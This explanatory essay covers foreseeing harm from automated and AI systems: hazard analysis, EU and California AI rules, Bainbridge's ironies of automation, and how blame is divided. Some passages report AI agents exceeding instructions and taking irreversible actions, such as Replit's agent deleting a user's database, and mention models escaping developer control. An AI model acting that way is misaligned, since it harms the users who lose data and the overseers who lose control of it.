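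None of these results shows that fewer people got hurt. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted requirements, and a longer list may contain more trivial ones. The evidence for using some systematic method is clearer than the evidence for choosing STPA over all the others.

A company can roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 per cent. If it found 60 per cent of all the hazards, there are 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 in total. Together the teams found 36, so about four are still missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

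### How seldom researchers look

Many people who build new systems use no such method. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American institutions about the unintended consequences of their work. All 20 thought it important to consider these consequences, and 18 had already experienced some, but none looked for them proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time considering them, and four said they spent none.

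Do and colleagues identify two main causes. The researchers had no established procedure to follow, and universities reward them for publishing quickly. Many also thought that the problem was someone else's responsibility or did not arise. Some relied on their university's ethics board, but these boards review risks to study participants, and American rules bar them from considering the wider effects on society. Others thought that their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that few people would ever use a research prototype. One of these researchers had released a demonstration that received more than a million hostile inputs from the public.

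Some students and professors also left responsibility to each other. Several students assumed their supervisors would notice any danger, while some professors thought students had learned what they needed in ethics courses.

Some conferences and funders require a statement about a project's effects on society, but the interviewees called these statements superficial, and one compared them to a bandage on a deeper wound. Researchers tend to write them at the end of a project, when the design is settled.

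This was a small study of academics, only nine of whom had released a product to the public, so it does not show how companies behave. It does suggest that telling designers to think about consequences will achieve little, since these researchers already agreed that they should but lacked a method and funded time to do it.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act will require such a method for systems it classes as high-risk, such as programs that sort job applicants, and AI that keeps certain products safe. Under Article 9, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the designer must run a risk management system throughout the machine's life. It must:

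- identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate other risks that come to light through monitoring after sale;
- take measures against the risks, so that those which remain are acceptable.

The designer must also set measures and probability thresholds, then test the system against them before release. Under Article 72, the designer must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, so the search for hazards continues after the sale.

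Article 9(3) limits the duties to risks that the designer can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or through technical information. Designers therefore do not have to solve problems outside their control. Read literally, though, the limit also excludes a serious danger that no design could reduce, even though the sensible response to such a danger might be not to sell the system.

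These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that sells its first unit just before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards.

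The regulation also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. If the delivery robots count as machinery, their designer will have to follow the EU's machinery rules instead. The European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to those rules, to apply by August 2028. Matthias's learning lifts might be subject to neither set of duties, because under the regulation, software meant only to improve performance or convenience does not have a safety function. But if the software's failure could endanger passengers, it would still count as a safety component.

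Raposo thinks, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only delayed its requirements. The delay lets designers see the standards before they have to comply. But people affected by these systems will wait longer for protection, and a company that could have begun its hazard analysis in 2026 has less reason to hurry.

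### Duties for the most powerful models

The 2026 changes did not postpone the separate rules for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Since August 2025, developers of models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) have had to test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also assess and reduce risks on a European scale, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

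California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

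SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as help with making biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. The developer must explain in a framework how it looks for these dangers, but the law does not prescribe a method. Outsiders can at least compare companies' frameworks and point out what is missing.

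These rules do not fully cover many ordinary software agents. An agent that books meetings and negotiates sponsorships is not high-risk under the AI Act merely because it acts alone. The company that trained the underlying model may have duties, but the company that turned it into an agent may have no specific duty to analyse its hazards. The second company would then have to work out from negligence and product liability law how much care it owes.

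### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 specifies how hard a designer must look for "foreseeable" risks. At a minimum, a designer should not be able to call a danger unforeseeable if a few weeks of ordinary hazard analysis would have identified it. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as requiring measures that reflect the state of the art. On that reading, designers should have to find more hazards as methods improve.

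The search for hazards also has to be worth its cost. Suppose the robot company assigned two engineers to the search half-time for five months, at a total cost of 50,000 euros. With the speed limiter fitted, its robots still cause 547,500 euros' worth of harm a year, so the search would pay for itself if it prevented about nine per cent of one year's harm. A student who builds a program to sort holiday photographs can reasonably stop looking after an afternoon, because the program can do little harm.

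The AI Act requires designers to set probability thresholds and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Both tasks need an estimate of how often a hazard will occur, which current methods can't reliably provide. STPA can show that an agent might send a payment to the wrong person, but not whether this will happen once in a thousand payments or once in a million. Forecasts of rare behaviour are still rough, especially for agents in new jobs. An honest designer would have to give a wide range and restrict the agent until monitoring had narrowed that range.

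Each incident report makes similar harm foreseeable, so a designer who collects the reports without reading them is in much the same position as someone who throws away a treadmill's operating booklet.

### When paperwork replaces thought

Critics of these duties worry that companies will produce documents instead of thinking about hazards. This happened with the British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise. AECL made a similar mistake when it put an unexplained probability into its analysis of the Therac-25.

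The objection is a good reason not to judge a search for hazards by the length of its report. But engineers who write nothing down can also fail to think, and nobody can check their reasoning. If AECL had been required to justify its figure to an outsider, it might have discovered that it could not do so.

A regulator can look for signs that the designers made a real effort to find hazards. If the hazard analysis of a new and complicated machine led to no change in its design, the engineers probably did it too late or didn't take it seriously. The regulator could also pick a hazard from the list and ask the engineers responsible for the relevant part, such as the brakes, what they did about it.

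The best check comes after release, when the robot company can count how many of its first hundred incident reports describe a hazard that was already on its list. If 90 do, the analysts searched fairly well. If only 40 do, the company should repeat the analysis before it sends out more robots.

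## Whether designers, deployers or users are best placed to foresee harm

The robot company can compare incident reports with its list of hazards only if the supermarket sends them, and the supermarket may hear of an incident only when a pedestrian complains. Designers, deployers and users each learn things the others need to know. They also differ in how much they can do about a danger once they know of it.

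### What each party can see

Designers know most about the machine. They have the test results, and they can correct a fault in every copy at once. They can also spot patterns that no single customer would notice. Suppose a fault injures someone once in two million trips, and 40 supermarket chains each run 100,000 trips a year. Each chain would see such an injury about once in 20 years and would probably take it for a freak accident. If all the chains report to the designer, it would see about two a year:

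40 × 100,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 2

Deployers know the place where the machine works. A supermarket that uses delivery robots knows that the school next door lets out at half past three and that a market fills the pavement on Saturdays. It can also change the robots' routes the same day, without waiting for new software.

Users know what they want from a system and are often the first to see it go wrong. Sebastian Heyneman knew how much he was willing to spend on a trip to Davos, which his agent's developer could not have known. But users often notice a failure too late to stop it, as Heyneman did because he was asleep while his agent was working.

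In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that the law should make the party best placed to weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison, pay for the accident. By that test, the designer should usually pay for accidents caused by bad brakes, and a supermarket should usually pay for those caused by sending its robots past a school at half past three. Because the best-placed party depends on the hazard, several parties can be responsible for different hazards of the same machine.

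### Models with no fixed job

The designer of a pavement robot knows roughly what it will be used for, but the developer of a general-purpose language model does not. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a company that gives all its employees the same AI assistant, which personnel staff start using to summarise CVs and compare job applicants. The developer never assessed the assistant for hiring, and the employer may not have noticed this use.

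A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still learn a lot from past conversations, as OpenAI did when it rehearsed its releases. It may know more about how people use the model than any one customer does. But it may have promised customers not to read their data, and it cannot tell from a request to "compare these two people" what will happen to them.

A developer that publishes its model's weights loses most of this knowledge and the power to correct the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy where the developer cannot see the logs or switch it off. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and others can train the old one to stop refusing dangerous requests. Publication does let outside researchers examine the model and perhaps find hazards that the developer missed, but by then only the people running the copies can act on these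 findings.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often deal with situations they cannot foresee by relying on a person to take over. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this often works badly. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Designers may automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable. But they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to include the rare and difficult cases. Operators also lose the practice they got from the easy cases. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. An operator who has only watched the machine for a long time may control it no better than a beginner.

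Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was running. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way.

Watching the machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

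She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes 50,000 trips a day, and 20 remote operators help the robots that get stuck. If one trip in 500 needs help, each operator handles five cases a day. If better software reduces this to one trip in 50,000, each operator handles about one case every 20 days, and it will probably be an unusual one.

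A designer who relies on an operator has to anticipate the operator's failures as well as the machine's. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, on the real controls or a simulator, and machines that fail in obvious ways. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, however. If a failure could develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. Where that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Boeing's assumption that pilots would react to MCAS within about four seconds falls well short of that standard.

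### The moral crumple zone

The operator may also take the blame for a system he or she barely controlled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. The two pilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that they mainly monitored. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

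American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish adds that regulators certified the autopilot as software, without certifying how it and the pilots would work together. By that standard the autopilot had worked correctly, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed.

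After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the press also blamed human error, because operators had switched off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, which the operators needed to know, and managers had put up with a recurring blockage for weeks rather than shut the reactor down.

Operators do not always take the blame. Elish expects moral crumple zones, where operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, mainly just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly. The Therac-25 accidents became public after investigators had spent months on the causes, and the press blamed the computer. The machine's operators could learn of an overdose only when a patient felt pain.

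Applying this idea to every operator can excuse too much. The Air France pilots had enough information to recover, and Uber's operator in Tempe was watching a video. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, even though the company had designed a job that depended on hours of uneventful monitoring. Both can be at fault, and blaming the operator does not improve the design.

### How people divide the blame

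Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people judge such cases. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. One of them drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the driver made a mistake. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had failed, they blamed the human more:

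| What participants read | Participants | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Short description, Study 1 | 786 | 16.9 |
| Short description, Study 2 | 382 | 17.5 |
| Choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| Realistic newspaper article, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The representative sample deserves the most weight, and it shows a very small gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. A result from Study 2 may matter more to designers. A car that drove itself with no human to share control scored 75.6 for blame and causal responsibility, compared with 59.5 when a human was supposed to supervise the machine and 48.5 when the human drove and the machine was the backup. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore put too little pressure on carmakers, and suggest that national safety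 rules may be needed.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found a much larger gap. Their 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself for a long time and then suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not blame the driver any less. On a 100-point scale, they held the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver. It made little difference whether drivers had chosen to read the news or their minds had wandered, although Bainbridge's argument implies that a designer should expect minds to wander.

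Other experiments seem to show the opposite. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), participants assigned more blame and thought the victim should receive more compensation when automation caused a crash than when a human driver did. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) also found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, however difficult the situation.

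These results can all be true because the experiments compared different things. People may judge a machine's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a human in another crash, yet blame the machine less when a human in the same car also failed. The human's role may also matter. In the first two of the three studies in *Who's to Blame*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, the human and the machine acted independently, and participants blamed whichever had broken a rule, treating human and machine equally.

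The crashes in these experiments were hypothetical, and jurors hear far more evidence than the participants did. The jury in the Tesla case put two thirds of the responsibility on the driver, but Tesla still faced a very large award. Even so, the experiments suggest a company could reduce its share of the blame by adding a human supervisor who has little chance of preventing an accident.

### Many hands, scattered knowledge

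Elish draws on a 1996 article by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who listed the problem of many hands among four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without being liable for it. People usually discuss the problem of many hands as one of dividing blame afterwards, but it also makes harm harder to foresee, because each person may know only part of what would reveal the danger.

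Suppose one team at the robot company improves the camera software so that it recognises glass walls, but the new version takes 0.3 seconds longer to respond. At 6 km/h, a robot travels half a metre in that time:

(6 ÷ 3.6) × 0.3 = 0.5 metres

Another team had earlier set the braking distance with 40 centimetres to spare. The camera and brakes each pass their tests, but the robot now stops ten centimetres too late. The company could prevent this by making one engineer responsible for the whole stopping distance.

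That is harder to do across several companies. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk from surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm, with looser limits for low-risk patients. The first vendor then releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly people. The ward system's designers tested it with the old estimates, so it may now miss a patient who is getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. The first vendor may not know who uses its estimates, and the second may not know that they have changed. The hospital knows that the two systems are connected, but not how either works internally.

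### The AI Act's division of duties

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act puts most duties, including risk management, on the designer, which it calls the provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think that a system may be dangerous even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report a serious incident first to the provider, which can change the design.

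A deployer can also become a provider. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone becomes a provider if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a program that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The retailer would probably become the provider of the modified program. It is less clear whether it would become the provider if it only lowered the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor supplied.

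The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it documents and technical access. This is sensible because the retailer cannot analyse hazards that only the vendor knows about. However, the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A model developer could put that in its terms, and a customer who ignored them would take on all the provider's duties without much of the knowledge needed to fulfil them. That may be fair to the developer, but it does not protect job applicants. A separate paragraph may fill part of this gap by requiring providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on what information to share.

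Schnurr also thinks that Article 25 suits AI agents badly, because it assumes that somebody decides to change a system's purpose. If a manager asks an agent to clear her inbox and it ranks the job applications it finds there, it is acting as a hiring system even though nobody chose to deploy one. Schnurr wrote for the think tank CERRE, in a project supported by its members Apple and Microsoft. Both companies have an interest in light duties, but the agent example is still a real difficulty for the law.

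Companies still lack most of the technical standards for the postponed rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for these systems, which covers quality management.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than the AI Act in relieving the user of responsibility. Before a car can count as self-driving, the authorities must be satisfied that it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, usually the carmaker or the software developer, must take responsibility for how the car drives as its "authorised self-driving entity".

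While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, but must still deal with matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the car breaks traffic rules, regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it withholds safety information it must give them. Under an earlier law, an injured person can claim from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

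The Act takes account of many of Bainbridge's worries. A car may ask its user to take over, but it must allow enough time and must cope safely if the user does not respond. The user loses immunity once that time runs out, so a small crumple zone remains. If nobody on board could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, so the deployer has duties too.

The immunity does not cover systems that need constant supervision, as Tesla's Autopilot did in the Florida case. The driver remains responsible for those, although people are bad at the kind of watching these systems require. The Act restricts marketing that could make drivers think such cars can drive themselves. Its main scheme is not due to start until the second half of 2027, so its effect on safety is still unknown.

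Lawmakers could draw this line because driving is a fairly distinct task, and a computer can record whether the person or the system was driving at each moment. By contrast, an office agent and its user may both work on the same contract for a week with no clear handover between them.

### What deployers of AI agents ought to know

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that deployers can no longer claim they had no way of knowing what an AI agent might do. News reports and studies have described agents that exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions, so deployers know or ought to know about this kind of harm. Because the legal test is only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, they treat an agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk. They conclude that a responsible director could not approve such an agent without a way to limit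 and withdraw its authority.

They extend the argument to agents that employees use without permission. Directors have to keep themselves informed about their company, so they may be at fault if they never ask whether staff use such agents.

Blycha and colleagues have a reason to stress the danger, because they are promoting their own system for registering and controlling agents, but their central argument does not depend on that system. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, a business that gives a coding agent unrestricted access to the only copy of its customer records can hardly call the loss unforeseeable. The argument is weaker for a florist who buys an agent to answer emails, has never heard of Replit and relies on the seller's assurance that the agent cannot delete anything. The law expects more inquiry from a bank than from a florist, and the florist can limit the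 agent only if the agent's designer has provided the controls.

Designers face legal claims over their agents too. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A designer may also share a deployer's legal position. Workday sells AI software for screening job applicants, and in 2024 a federal court let a case proceed on the claim that it had acted as the employers' agent.

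### When sharing the duty helps

Giving two parties the same duty can make them less careful. Suppose someone who checks an agent's payments catches 80 per cent of the bad ones and so misses 20 per cent. Two people who check independently and just as carefully would miss only 4 per cent:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only half, together they miss 25 per cent:

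0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The company would then have done better with one careful checker. The students and professors who left it to each other to think about the consequences of their research had the same problem.

Sharing responsibility for foreseeing harm works better when each party has a separate task suited to what it knows and must tell the others what it finds. For example, the designer of a delivery robot can state the steepest slope on which its brakes are safe, and a supermarket that uses the robot can measure its ramps. If their contract requires only that both "ensure safe operation", the designer may assume that somebody has measured the ramps, while the supermarket may assume that the robot can handle any ramp.

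The hospital could divide the work in a similar way. The vendor of the surgical-risk program would announce how each update will shift its scores, and the vendor of the ward system would state which scores it has tested its alarms with. The hospital would then run the new version on last month's patient records and compare the alarms with what happened to those patients. If either vendor failed to supply this information, the hospital could refuse to install the update.
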